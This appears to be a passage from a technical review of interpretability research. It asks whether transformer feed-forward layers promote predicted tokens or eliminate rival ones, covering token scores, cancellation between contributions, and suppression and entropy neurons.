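Some sub-updates do push the loser down, even though its mean score is near zero. In an average GPT-2 elimination event, at least one dominant sub-update gives the loser a score of about −3.6, and others offset it. Single neurons commonly suppress single tokens in these data, but the sub-updates don't push the loser down on balance.

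The evidence for promotion is much weaker in WikiLM. Its winners receive a mean score below 0.01, so the ten dominant sub-updates together add less than 0.1, although the strongest alone adds 1.2. Since these sub-updates hardly raise the winner, its move into first place must come from the rest of the layer or from lower scores for its rivals. The maximum scores do favor promotion, because they are higher for winners than for losers (1.2 against 0.5) and larger in magnitude than the winners' minimum scores. But one sub-update that favors a token doesn't raise it if the other nine cancel the effect. The experiment is therefore least informative about WikiLM, the model for which the veto conjecture was proposed.

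### Scores in each layer

A second analysis covered every layer, not only the events. At each layer, Geva and colleagues took the token that ranked first before the update and computed its scores from the ten dominant sub-updates. Through most of both networks, the mean score was zero or above, so on average the dominant sub-updates promoted the leading token or had no net effect on it. If feed-forward layers routinely eliminated the leading token, these means should be negative. The maximum scores peaked in layers 3 to 5 of GPT-2 and layers 4 to 11 of WikiLM. The GPT-2 peaks are less informative because readings through the unembedding are least reliable in early layers.

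The pattern changes in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM. Scores spread widely in both directions, and some dominant sub-updates strongly push down the leading token.

To find the sources of these extremes, the researchers grouped each model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. They then checked which clusters were active when a sub-update gave the leading token a score beyond ±10 in GPT-2 or ±5 in WikiLM. A few clusters, containing only 1.7% of the value vectors in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM, accounted for nearly all of the extremes. These vectors fall into two groups. One group is in the upper layers and favors unlikely tokens, such as rare words. The other is scattered across all layers and favors common tokens, such as "the" and other stopwords. Both groups are active mostly when the input has three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is obvious,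 such as the period at the end of a sentence.

The paper suggests that the vectors favoring unlikely tokens, which it calls "saturation vectors", pass on a finished prediction without changing the top of the ranking. A sub-update can lower the leading token's logit by 10 and leave it in first place if the other leading tokens fall by a similar amount. Suppose that the two leading tokens have logits of 20 and 18 and a rare word has −10. A sub-update that adds −10 to both leaders and +5 to the rare word changes the logits to 10, 8 and −5. The gap between the leaders is still 2 and the rare word is still far behind, so the probabilities hardly change and the large negative score does not eliminate any token. Checking whether this happens in the last layers would require the scores of the other leading candidates, which this analysis did not include.

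### Stopping the computation early

If dominant sub-updates bring a prediction to the top, they might also indicate when the prediction has stopped changing. Geva and colleagues tested this in WikiLM with an early-exit rule, which saves time by stopping the computation before the last layer.

The researchers built the rule from 9,000 validation examples and tested it on another 1,000. At every layer, they recorded which clusters the ten dominant sub-updates belonged to and whether the prediction had settled by that layer. For a new example, the rule compares the active clusters with the recorded ones. It stops the computation when the active clusters overlap more with those of settled predictions than with those of predictions that settled later.

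The prediction at the exit layer matched the model's final prediction in 94.1% of cases, and the rule saved an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers, or 20%. Classifiers trained on the full stream or on the layer's whole output reached 93% to 94% accuracy and saved about 19%. The paper also reports how often predictions settle at each layer. Those counts imply that a perfect rule would have saved about 38%, so the cluster rule achieved roughly half of the possible savings.

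This shows that ten sub-updates contain about as much information about settling as the whole stream does. It has little bearing on promotion, because the rule never uses the sign of any token's score. Sub-updates that regularly appear when the layer has just eliminated a rival would be just as useful for deciding when to stop. (The paper's other application, an experiment on toxic text that switches value vectors on, tests promotion more directly.)

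The savings from stopping early have also shrunk in newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured an upper limit on these savings by letting each model stop once a layer's logits were similar enough to those of the final layer, which a real system could not know in advance. They allowed accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, but Llama3-8B, Llama4-Scout, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B could each skip less than 1%. The exception was gpt-oss-20B, at 7.3%. These figures are not comparable with the 20% in WikiLM, because requiring similar logits is stricter than requiring the same top token. The drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is better evidence that the savings have shrunk, because both models were tested with the same criterion.

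### What ten sub-updates leave out

Ten sub-updates are 0.24% of the sub-updates in a layer. Geva and colleagues found that they typically account for about 5% of the layer's summed magnitude, which is the total of $|m_i|\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert$ over all neurons. The share exceeds 10% in some layers, including layers 8 to 16 of WikiLM. The other sub-updates, which typically account for about 95%, could in principle reverse the result.

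The 5% figure understates the importance of the ten, because many small vectors pointing in different directions largely cancel. Suppose the ten vectors all have one length, the other 4,086 all have another, and all directions are unrelated. The squared length of the layer's output is then roughly the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. If the summed magnitude is 1, the ten contribute $10 \times 0.005^2 = 0.00025$, and the others contribute $4086 \times (0.95/4086)^2 \approx 0.00022$. With 5% of the summed magnitude, the ten would account for slightly more than half of the output's squared length. Real value vectors don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the actual share may differ.

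A larger problem is that small scores add up over thousands of neurons. The random sub-updates give GPT-2's winners a mean score of 0.01. If that mean holds for all 4096 neurons in the layer, their scores total $4096 \times 0.01 \approx 41$, three times the total from the ten dominant sub-updates. The table rounds to two decimals, so the true total could be from about 20 to 61. A positive total is consistent with promotion, although part of it may be an offset that all tokens share.

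For losing tokens, the table gives the mean only as "< 0.01". A mean of −0.002 would be indistinguishable from zero at this precision, but over 4,096 sub-updates it would add up to about −8, far outweighing the +1 from the dominant ten. The published numbers therefore do not show whether the layer as a whole raises or lowers the losing token's score.

The paper's annotation study is also a reason to be cautious about generalizing from single neurons to whole layers. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each sampled value vector and marked patterns that at least four of the tokens shared, such as drinks or past-tense verbs. They assigned 55.1% of the tokens to a pattern in WikiLM and 37% in a 12-layer GPT-2. For the top tokens of whole feed-forward outputs, the shares were 39.4% and 46%, but many of these patterns consisted of stopwords and punctuation. Excluding those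 tokens lowered the shares to 19.7% and 11.8% but hardly changed the shares for single value vectors.

A layer's output can thus favor quite different tokens from those its individual value vectors favor. This agrees with the 2020 result that a layer's top token usually matches none of its value vectors' top tokens. The annotation supports the claim that sub-updates promote concepts, but not the claim that the layer promotes the winning token. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of value vectors may have their own meanings.

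Ye and colleagues partly updated the first claim by finding that neurons in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 are about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts. But their automatic tests mostly concern which texts activate a neuron, and do not measure which tokens' scores its value vector raises or lowers.

### Scores without a reference token

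The table gives the winner's scores only in saturation events and the loser's only in elimination events, and these are often different updates in different layers. It therefore cannot show the difference between the two tokens' scores in a single update. That difference would not depend on a baseline.

Without that difference, a raw mean of 0.1 does not necessarily mean that the layer left a token alone. Suppose that the dominant sub-updates in GPT-2 give every plausible candidate a mean score of 0.7, a figure invented for illustration. Relative to the other candidates, the winner's 1.3 would then be a rise of 0.6 and the loser's 0.1 a drop of 0.6, which is an even mixture of promotion and elimination. The gap of 1.2 between winners and losers would not distinguish the three mechanisms, since all of them predict such a gap.

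The comparison with random sub-updates shows that the dominant sub-updates have unusually large scores, but not whether the scores of winners and losers are unusual compared with those of other tokens. Testing that would require the scores of a token that is neither, such as the one in fifth place. A large offset shared by all tokens is a realistic possibility in GPT-2, where the logits of predicted tokens are typically far below zero.

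The definition of an elimination event may also favor small scores. It selects the largest drop in rank, and a token drops many places most easily when many others score almost as high. A slight change is then enough to move it from first place to twentieth. If only one other token is close, a strong push against the top token might move it only to second place, and the definition would exclude that update if another layer caused a larger drop among closely scored tokens. Geva and colleagues did not weight events by the eliminated token's probability.

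An average near zero is also consistent with the layer pushing down some losing tokens. The token the model has just read may be one of them. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examines neurons that respond to particular input tokens and reports that over 80% of them write in a direction that points away from the token that activates them. If an early layer ranks the input token first, such neurons would help to remove it. The 2022 table does not separate these cases from the rest.

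### Predictions that settle in the last layer

The saturation events exclude the final layer, where many of GPT-2's predictions settle. In the paper's count over 10,000 examples, 34.15% of GPT-2's predictions settled only in layer 24, its last, and another 14.5% settled in layer 23. In WikiLM, 15.2% settled in the last layer. The excluded updates come from the part of the network where the leading token receives strongly negative scores, so elimination could be more common among them than among the events in the table.

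The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's figures for GPT-2 do not quite agree. If 34% of predictions settle in the last layer, about 1,317 of 2,000 examples should settle earlier, but the paper reports 1,579 saturation events before the last layer. The two figures come from different samples, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. By either count, the test leaves out at least a fifth of GPT-2's predictions.

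Late settling is common in newer models too. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) ran six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters on nine prompts and recorded the layer after which the top token no longer changed. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B and was above half in five of the six models. With the same cutoff, the 2022 counts give 73% for GPT-2 and 46% for WikiLM.

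Llama's figure may be low partly because the model generated repetitive text. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it fell into a loop, which is easy to predict, and used only 45 different tokens. Hu's measurements show when predictions settle but not whether feed-forward or attention layers settle them, because they don't separate the two kinds of update.

A prediction can also settle late even when the last layers change the logits little. Wei and colleagues found that the logits of gpt-oss-20B resemble the final ones from early on, while closely matched candidates keep swapping positions near the top of the ranking. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small change in their logits is enough to switch their order. Counting saturation events gives these small changes the same weight as large ones.

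### Tests on other models

WikiLM and this GPT-2 are small by current standards, and neither has gated neurons. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of saturation and elimination scores on a newer model. The method would work for gated neurons without modification, because the scores already include the sign of the coefficient.

Other researchers have since found saturation events in more models. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) shows them in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, though only on a single prompt. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues found them in GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text, as well as in an image classifier and a speech recognition model. They also found that the first-ranked token tends to settle first, then the second, then the third.

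The same order appeared, down to the fourth token, in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. This is probably because each layer adds to a stream that keeps growing, so later updates change it proportionally less, and because the gap between the first and second tokens is usually larger than the gaps further down. An untrained network has learned nothing about which tokens to promote, so the existence of saturation events is not evidence for promotion. The argument therefore depends entirely on the scores.

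Oskin comes closest to replicating the score measurement. The analysis covers all layers and neurons, removes the shared offset, and compares the winning and losing tokens at the same position. In six models, including Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the losing token's net contribution stayed positive in at least 95% of cases. This answers several of the objections above, although the totals include attention as well as feed-forward layers.

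*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also looked for suppression in the late feed-forward layers of a single model. It used patching, which copies one component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on a contrasting prompt and measures how the answer changes. Earlier patches of the whole stream had shown the late layers suppressing one of the two answers, and the researchers conjectured that feed-forward layers 28 to 35 were responsible.

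Results from patching the feed-forward outputs, averaged over 160 pairs of prompts, did not support the conjecture. These layers mostly reinforced the answer that attention had already favored. Their largest effect on the difference between the two answers' logits was 0.131, compared with 0.308 for attention, and no single feed-forward layer produced suppression on the scale seen in the whole stream. The test patched one layer at a time, so it does not rule out several layers suppressing an answer together through small individual effects.

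## Counting every contribution for and against a prediction

The 2022 comparison of winning and losing tokens used only ten sub-updates per layer, so the thousands of smaller scores it left out could have reversed its result. Oskin avoids this problem by scoring every feed-forward neuron in a model and every channel of every attention head. The contributions for and against the predicted token nearly cancel, and the negative ones alone add up to several times the difference between the two totals. Negative contributions to the winning token work against the prediction, so they would amount to elimination only if losing tokens received more of them.

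### An exact sum for each token

Most of the measurements come from the baseline, a 12-layer model that Oskin trained on web pages using the GPT-2 small architecture. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864, and 12 attention heads with 64 channels each. A channel collects one number from the positions its head attends to and multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, much as a neuron multiplies its value vector by its coefficient, so one formula can score both. Oskin calls both neurons and channels components, and the baseline has 46,080 of them.

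Relative to the average logit $\bar{z}$ over the vocabulary, the logit of token $w$ is

$$z_w - \bar{z} = b_w + \sum_u \kappa_u(w)$$

Here $\kappa_u(w)$ is the contribution of component $u$, computed with Oskin's centered formula for a single neuron, whether $u$ is a neuron or a channel. The sum runs over all components, and $b_w$ is the direct contribution of the input embeddings, which Oskin leaves out of the counts. The sum is exact for a given text because the formula uses the stream size the model actually produced.

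Let $P$ be the total of a token's positive contributions and $Q$ the absolute value of the total of its negative contributions. The net contribution is $N = P - Q$, and the gross contribution is $P + Q$. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which analyzes a different kind of network, calls the ratio of gross to net the cancellation. In that network, the same net effect sometimes came from many small contributions and sometimes from strong ones that nearly cancelled.

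In the baseline, $Q$ is typically 20 times $N$, so for every logit of net contribution, the components add about 21 logits and subtract about 20. Across eighteen models (six that Oskin trained and twelve from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters), the median ratio of $Q$ to $N$ is 7.

These ratios depend on how finely one divides the model. If a component contributes +1 because its two parts contribute +3 and −2, counting the parts separately raises the gross contribution from 1 to 5 but leaves the net at 1. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions*, cancellation roughly tripled when the analysis moved from single connections to whole paths.

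### How many components carry a prediction

Oskin ranked the baseline's components by contribution for 115 predictions with probabilities of at least 0.3, and counted how many were needed to reach 90% of the total. The count depends on which total one uses.

| Total | Components needed (median) | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Net, $P - Q$ | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive only, $P$ | 11,974 | 26% |
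| Absolute, $P + Q$ | 23,971 | 52% |

An invented example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose five components contribute +2 each, a thousand contribute +0.1 each and another thousand contribute −0.1 each. The net is 10, the positive total is 110 and the absolute total is 210. The five large components are enough to reach 90% of the net, but reaching 90% of the positive total takes 895 components, and reaching 90% of the absolute total takes 1,795. Oskin argues that the net is the right choice because the thousands of small contributions cancel and do not explain the prediction.

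However, a small count does not prove that a few components are special. If 100 components contributed +1 each and 90 contributed −1 each, the net would be 10, and any nine of the positive components would add up to 90% of it, although they would be no different from the other 91.

Removing components provides better evidence. Setting the highest-ranked components to zero changed the baseline's prediction in 73% of cases, and in those cases it took a median of 13 removals. Removing the same number of components at random changed at most about 5% of predictions.

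Oskin also searched for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction when every other component at that position is set to zero. The median set in the baseline has eight members, mostly feed-forward neurons, while eight random components never reproduced the token. But zeroing the rest also removes everything that favored rival tokens, which leaves nothing to eliminate, so the search can't show whether the complete model needs to push rivals down.

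In the twelve models from other developers, the net count ranges from 31 components in OPT-125M to 330 in Mistral 7B, and the absolute count from about 3,300 to 210,000. OPT-125M, the only one with ReLU neurons, has by far the least cancellation, probably because an inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero. The 16-layer WikiText model that prompted the veto conjecture also uses ReLU, so its contributions may have cancelled less than those of most current models.

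### How promoters combine

The components that contribute most to a prediction rarely promote the predicted token most strongly. After a text that ends in "referendum is looking more and more", the baseline predicts "likely" with 58% probability, and 56 components together account for 90% of the net contribution. One of them, a neuron in layer 8, responds to words such as "more" and "very", and "likely" is tenth among the tokens it promotes. A neuron in layer 9 promotes "will", "may" and "might", and "likely" is fourteenth. Another, in layer 7, mainly promotes word endings such as "es" and "ing". Removing it changes the prediction, even though "likely" ranks below 3,000th among its tokens.

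Oskin measured how closely such outputs point toward the predicted token, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. A typical contributor scores 0.07 and the strongest about 0.16, but their sum reaches 0.45. The outputs are almost perpendicular to one another, with an average similarity of 0.004, so they share little besides a small component in the predicted token's direction. This fits the 2020 finding that a layer's top token usually matches none of its value vectors' top tokens.

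The formula keeps the coefficient's sign, so the promoters also include components with negative coefficients. In the gated models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, these make up nearly half of the components that carry a prediction.

### Two candidates in two contexts

Comparing promotion and elimination directly requires positions where the model has two plausible next tokens. Oskin looked for pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. For example, two texts might both reach "at the end of the", with the model predicting "season" in one and "war" in the other. Each token is then the prediction in one context and the rejected alternative in the other.

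The test used a hundred pairs in each of six models: GPT-2, Gemma-3 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the baseline and two variants of the baseline. One variant has sigmoid neurons, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, and the other has neurons that compute logical operations on two inputs. The table gives the number of components needed to reach 90% of each token's net contribution. For the last column, Oskin took the sixteen strongest promoters of a token where it wins and measured how much of their contribution remains where it loses.

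| Model | Components for the winner | Components for the loser | Loser's push kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74 | 39 | 60% |
| Sigmoid variant | 58 | 41 | 67% |
| Logical variant | 39 | 22 | 73% |
| GPT-2 124M | 80 | 60 | 67% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 250 | 212 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 146 | 126 | 54% |

The loser's net contribution stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs, and the winner led by a median of three to five logits. Oskin concludes that the winner is simply promoted more strongly. The loser's promoters also weaken, by between 27% and 52%, so part of the winner's lead comes from reduced support for the loser, which is different from elimination.

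Models also promote many tokens that don't win. The loser receives 63% to 84% of the winner's net contribution, and another token from the model's top fifty receives 43% to 79%. A random vocabulary token receives none. The winner and the loser share about four to eight of their top sixteen promoters.

The positive net contribution is weaker evidence against elimination than it seems, because contributions are measured relative to the average token in the vocabulary, and a plausible next word nearly always has a higher logit than that average. A component could lower "war" by several logits and still leave it far above most of the vocabulary. The test does rule out elimination strong enough to drop the losing candidate to the level of an unrelated word.

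The result also depends on the training run. In one of five usable baseline runs, which differ only in their random starting weights and data order, the loser's net contribution was negative in 39% of pairs. Four attention channels in layer 1 caused this by writing almost the same large vector at every position. Subtracting each component's average output reduced the figure to 3%. These channels push in the same way whatever the text, so they are not lowering the loser's score in response to the context.

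### Are any components aimed at the loser?

Negative contributions could still matter if some of them specifically lowered the logits of losing candidates. An appendix to Oskin's paper tests this by comparing the loser with another token from the top fifty and with a random vocabulary token. For each token, it divides the negative total $Q$ by the positive total $P$. It also removes the eight components that lower the token's logit most and measures how much the logit rises.

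| Model | $Q/P$, loser | $Q/P$, top-fifty token | $Q/P$, random token | Rise in logit, loser | Rise in logit, top-fifty token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Sigmoid variant | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Logical variant | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
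| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

If components singled out the loser, its ratio should be higher than the other top-fifty token's, but it is slightly lower in all six models. The loser's negative contributions are also spread across many components. It takes 16% to 26% of all components to account for 90% of them, almost exactly the share Oskin finds after randomly shuffling the signs of the loser's contributions. No single component stands out as switching on to push the loser down in the context where it loses.

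Removing eight promoters of the winner changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs. Removing eight suppressors of the loser made the loser the prediction in 8% to 26% of pairs. Oskin expects removing suppressors to have the same effect for any token.

Removing promoters counts as a success if any other token overtakes the winner, but removing suppressors counts only if the loser overtakes it. Eight suppressors are also a tiny part of the negative total. Removing them raises the loser by a median of at most 2.3 logits, less than the winner's typical lead of three to five. The test is therefore good evidence against a few strong suppressors deciding the prediction, but it provides little evidence about the combined effect of thousands of weak ones.

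The totals don't settle the question of weak suppressors either. In Oskin's six models, the loser's positive total is 94% to 99% of the winner's, while its net contribution is 63% to 84%. If the winner receives +8.0 and −7.0, its net is 1.0. A loser with +7.7 and −7.0 has a net of 0.7, and its whole deficit comes from weaker promotion. A loser with +7.9 and −7.2 has the same net, but two thirds of its deficit comes from stronger suppression. Both examples fit the reported ranges. When the totals nearly cancel, a difference of one or two percent in either can change the interpretation.

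### Cancellation as upkeep

Oskin interprets most of the cancelling contributions as upkeep of the residual stream. Layers have to pass information along and keep many kinds of content separate in the same vector. This upkeep should not systematically raise or lower the predicted token's logit, so its positive and negative effects on that logit would largely cancel.

A good part of the cancelling amount does not depend on the text. Oskin split each component's activity into its average over positions and the deviation from that average. The average accounts for about three quarters of the gross contribution in the baseline, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. Removing the average barely changed the results of the loser comparison.

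Another test fitted one linear map per layer to predict the layer's whole update (attention and feed-forward together) from the stream it receives. On new text, the map accounted for 74% of the update in the baseline when measured by length, or about 55% by squared length, the more common measure of explained variation. Replacing one layer's output with the map's prediction left the model's top token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases. Much of a layer's update is therefore a fixed linear transformation of its input.

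A routine transformation can still eliminate tokens. For example, a layer that always subtracted a fifth of the residual stream's component along certain token directions would fit a linear map perfectly, but it would also lower those tokens' scores whenever they were leading. The linear fit can't distinguish this damping from routine changes that don't suppress tokens.

Oskin also considered whether the remaining components store information for later tokens. Keeping only the roughly 57 components that carry the current prediction harmed predictions of the next 512 tokens as much as keeping 57 random ones. But both versions delete more than 99.8% of the components at that position, so they would do similar damage even if the deleted ones did store such information. Stronger evidence against such storage is that the average prediction loss rose by less than 0.1 over the next sixteen tokens,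 though those tokens could still draw on every other position.

### Feed-forward and attention contributions separately

The pair tests combine neurons and attention channels, so they do not directly answer the question about feed-forward layers, but some of Oskin's other results separate the two. Attention channels make up 27% of the components that carry a prediction in the baseline and 22% to 40% in eleven models from other developers. Their share of the negative total is roughly proportional to their number, so in the baseline, feed-forward neurons, which are 80% of the components, account for about 80% of the negative total.

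An earlier analysis in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) added up the contributions of whole layers in five models with the same architecture as the baseline. The last few feed-forward layers contribute almost all of the predicted token's logit, and the final one alone contributes about a third. Attention contributes almost nothing in total, even though individual attention channels rank among the strongest promoters, presumably because other channels cancel them.

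The same analysis suggests that some elimination may also occur. Besides raising the predicted token, each layer's output favors various other tokens, and these effects largely cancel. After the last layer, only 0.18 times as much of them remains as would if the outputs pointed in unrelated random directions. This is more cancellation than chance would produce, so the last layer probably removes some of what earlier layers added in favor of other tokens.

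Oskin also trained versions of the model with a penalty that pushed every layer's stream toward the final prediction. In the six usable versions, feed-forward layers contributed an average of +9,103 to the predicted token and attention contributed −8,113, although the models performed nearly as well as the baseline. The negative contributions were all to the predicted token itself, so a large negative total can occur without any rival tokens being eliminated.

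Feed-forward layers can favor a token even when the prompt forbids it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured contributions to the logit of a word the model was told not to use. Feed-forward layers contributed +9.7 and attention −1.2 when the model obeyed, compared with +12.4 and −0.8 when it failed. In both cases, feed-forward layers promoted the forbidden word at every late layer, but they contributed less when the model obeyed. These raw scores may include an offset shared by all tokens. Still, the feed-forward contribution differed by 2.7 between the two outcomes and the attention contribution by only 0.4, which suggests that feed-forward layers mattered more than attention.

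### What direct contributions miss

Like all token scores, these counts include only direct effects. If a neuron lowers a rival's score by switching off one of the rival's promoters in a later layer, the counts do not attribute that reduction to the neuron. In the pair test, the reduction would appear as weaker promotion of the loser. Some of the lost support in the table of pairs could therefore be indirect elimination.

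Direct contributions can also include output that later layers remove. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found attention heads in a 4-layer model that consistently erase the output of earlier heads. If one head adds 3 to a token's logit and a later head subtracts 3, both have large direct contributions, which increase the gross total but leave the net contribution unchanged.

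The method overstates the importance of late layers because they write more directly into the final logits. In the baseline, it attributes about twice as much direct contribution to the later half of the layers as to the earlier half. Yet removing the sixteen strongest components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. Self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for part of the loss, complicates the removal test.

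The counts cover only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, and such confident predictions depend on fewer components than uncertain ones. The eighteen models also exclude two common designs: models that compute attention and feed-forward outputs in parallel from the same input, such as Pythia, and mixture-of-experts models, such as gpt-oss-120b. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router that selects the feed-forward blocks adds nothing to the residual stream, so it would receive no credit even if it prevented a token from being predicted by leaving out the block that promotes it.

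## What neuron weights show about adding and removing

A neuron's weights are the same for every input, so researchers can classify all the neurons in a model without running it on any text. One method projects the value vector through the unembedding to see which tokens it raises or lowers. Another compares the value vector with the neuron's input weights to see whether the neuron adds to the direction that activates it or subtracts from it. Both methods find many neurons that lower or subtract something. But weights do not show how often a neuron is active or how large its coefficient gets, so counting these neurons does not measure how much elimination the layers do.

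### Prediction and suppression neurons

If a value vector points in a random direction, its static scores across the vocabulary form roughly a bell curve. If it mainly affects a particular set of tokens, a small group of scores lies far out on one side. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such vectors using kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has extreme outliers, and skewness, whose sign shows which side they are on. Neurons with high kurtosis are called prediction neurons if the skewness is positive, because they raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons if it is negative, because they lower them.

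Suppose a value vector gives 300 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 a score of −1 and the rest 0. The kurtosis is about 165, compared with 3 for a bell curve, and the skewness is about −12.8. If the 300 scores were +1 instead, the kurtosis would be the same and the skewness would be about +12.8. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither statistic, so the labels avoid the baseline problem that affects raw token scores.

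One suppression neuron in GPT-2 lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which are probably years. Other neurons raise or lower the probability of second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Prediction neurons become common in the second half of the network. Suppression neurons typically come later, and their number rises sharply near the end.

These roles probably recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random starting weights, on 100 million tokens. Of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, 1,253 had close counterparts in the others that were active on the same inputs. These shared neurons tended to have high kurtosis.

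Suppression neurons seem to fire when the next token could plausibly come from the set they suppress but the model is uncertain. The year neuron is therefore most active where a year is plausible, and many of those texts do continue with a year. Lowering all years at that point could correct an overconfident guess or let a different kind of word overtake the leading year, and the neuron's weights are the same in both cases.

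The labels "prediction neuron" and "suppression neuron" are less useful in gated models, where negative coefficients are common. A large negative coefficient turns a suppression neuron into a prediction neuron. High kurtosis still identifies the tokens a neuron affects, but skewness does not show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses them on a given input.

A gated neuron can also have several unrelated roles. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of individual neurons into parts that correspond to different sets of tokens. In one Gemma-2-2B neuron, separate parts of the gate vector correspond to words about time, to negation and to code for graphical interfaces. For each part, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched its description and 40 neutral ones, and the matching sentences activated the neuron more strongly. The examples include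 only parts that passed this test, and they show what activates the neuron, not what it writes. Still, they suggest that a short list of top tokens can miss most of a neuron's functions.

### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons change the probabilities without favoring any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies entropy neurons, which have unusually long value vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. An entropy neuron adds very little to any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits.

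For example, if an entropy neuron makes the stream 25% longer, logits of 3, 2 and 0 become 2.4, 1.6 and 0. The probabilities change from about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% to about 65%, 29% and 6%. The leading token loses probability, but the ranking stays the same. This is neither promotion nor elimination, although someone who tracked only the leading token's probability could mistake it for suppression.

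The study found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they also occur in the newer Llama-3-8B. They are rare, making up less than 0.2% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer of the models in which researchers counted them. Their direct token scores are small, so a search for extreme scores would miss them, but researchers can identify them by the length of their value vectors.

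The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. This moves the prediction toward or away from common words such as "the".

The researchers tested six of these neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, using 100 sequences that each consisted of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Four of the neurons became much more active on the second copy, where the model could predict the text by repeating the first. Moving three of them back toward their average activity raised the entropy of the model's predictions, so they had been making the model more confident. Undoing one neuron's change in activity slightly increased the error on easily predicted tokens but reduced the error on difficult ones by more.

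A neuron that moves the output away from common words lowers the scores of many competing words at once, so it comes closer to elimination than an entropy neuron does. But it lowers them based on how common the words are, not how well they fit the text.

### Removing the token just read

*Neurons in Large Language Models* found that most token-detecting neurons in the early layers remove information about the token that activates them. These neurons also promote plausible next tokens. The study examined the OPT family of models, which have ReLU neurons and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

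The removal is useful because OPT uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to compute logits. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", unembedding the initial stream therefore gives a strong prediction of another "in". This helps explain why the logit lens often returned the input token in OPT-125M. The model has to remove or outweigh that token before it can predict anything else.

This removal gives a token a negative score, but it differs from eliminating a rival. A rival is a token that the text makes plausible, such as "Manhattan" when the model is about to predict "New". To eliminate "Manhattan", a neuron would have to respond to evidence in the text that favors "New". A neuron that removes "in" can do so without such evidence, in any sentence containing that word. Removal and elimination overlap only when repetition is plausible, as after the first "bye" in "bye bye".

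In models with separate input and output embeddings, removing the input token does not necessarily lower any logit. The direction that represents "in" as an input may have little effect on the score for "in" as an output. The neuron would then remove information from the residual stream without directly affecting the prediction. Negative scores for the current token are therefore weak evidence for elimination in general, even when most token-detecting neurons produce them.

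### Value vectors along or against the input weights

Comparing a neuron's value vector with its own input weights doesn't involve the vocabulary, so it also works in layers where readings through the unembedding are unreliable. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. An active ReLU neuron adds more of the direction that activated it if the similarity is close to 1, and subtracts that direction if it is close to −1. Gerstner and Schütze call these effects enrichment and depletion, and later work calls them strengthening and weakening.

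Gated neurons have two input vectors, so Gerstner and Schütze divide these neurons into six classes. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This threshold is demanding, because cosines between random vectors with 3,072 dimensions typically differ from zero by only about 0.02.

| Value vector compared with linear input vector | Gate vector parallel to value vector | Gate vector unrelated to value vector |
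|---|---|---|
| Same direction | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

Only the absolute value of the cosine between a gated neuron's gate vector and its value vector matters, because the sign of the value vector is arbitrary.

Suppose a neuron's gate responds when the model is predicting a verb, and its linear input vector points toward the word "review". With the gate open, a conditional depletion neuron subtracts "review" if the stream points toward it and adds "review" if the stream points away from it. In both cases, this brings the stream closer to neutral on "review". A conditional enrichment neuron instead pushes the stream further in the direction it already leans, whether toward "review" or away from it.

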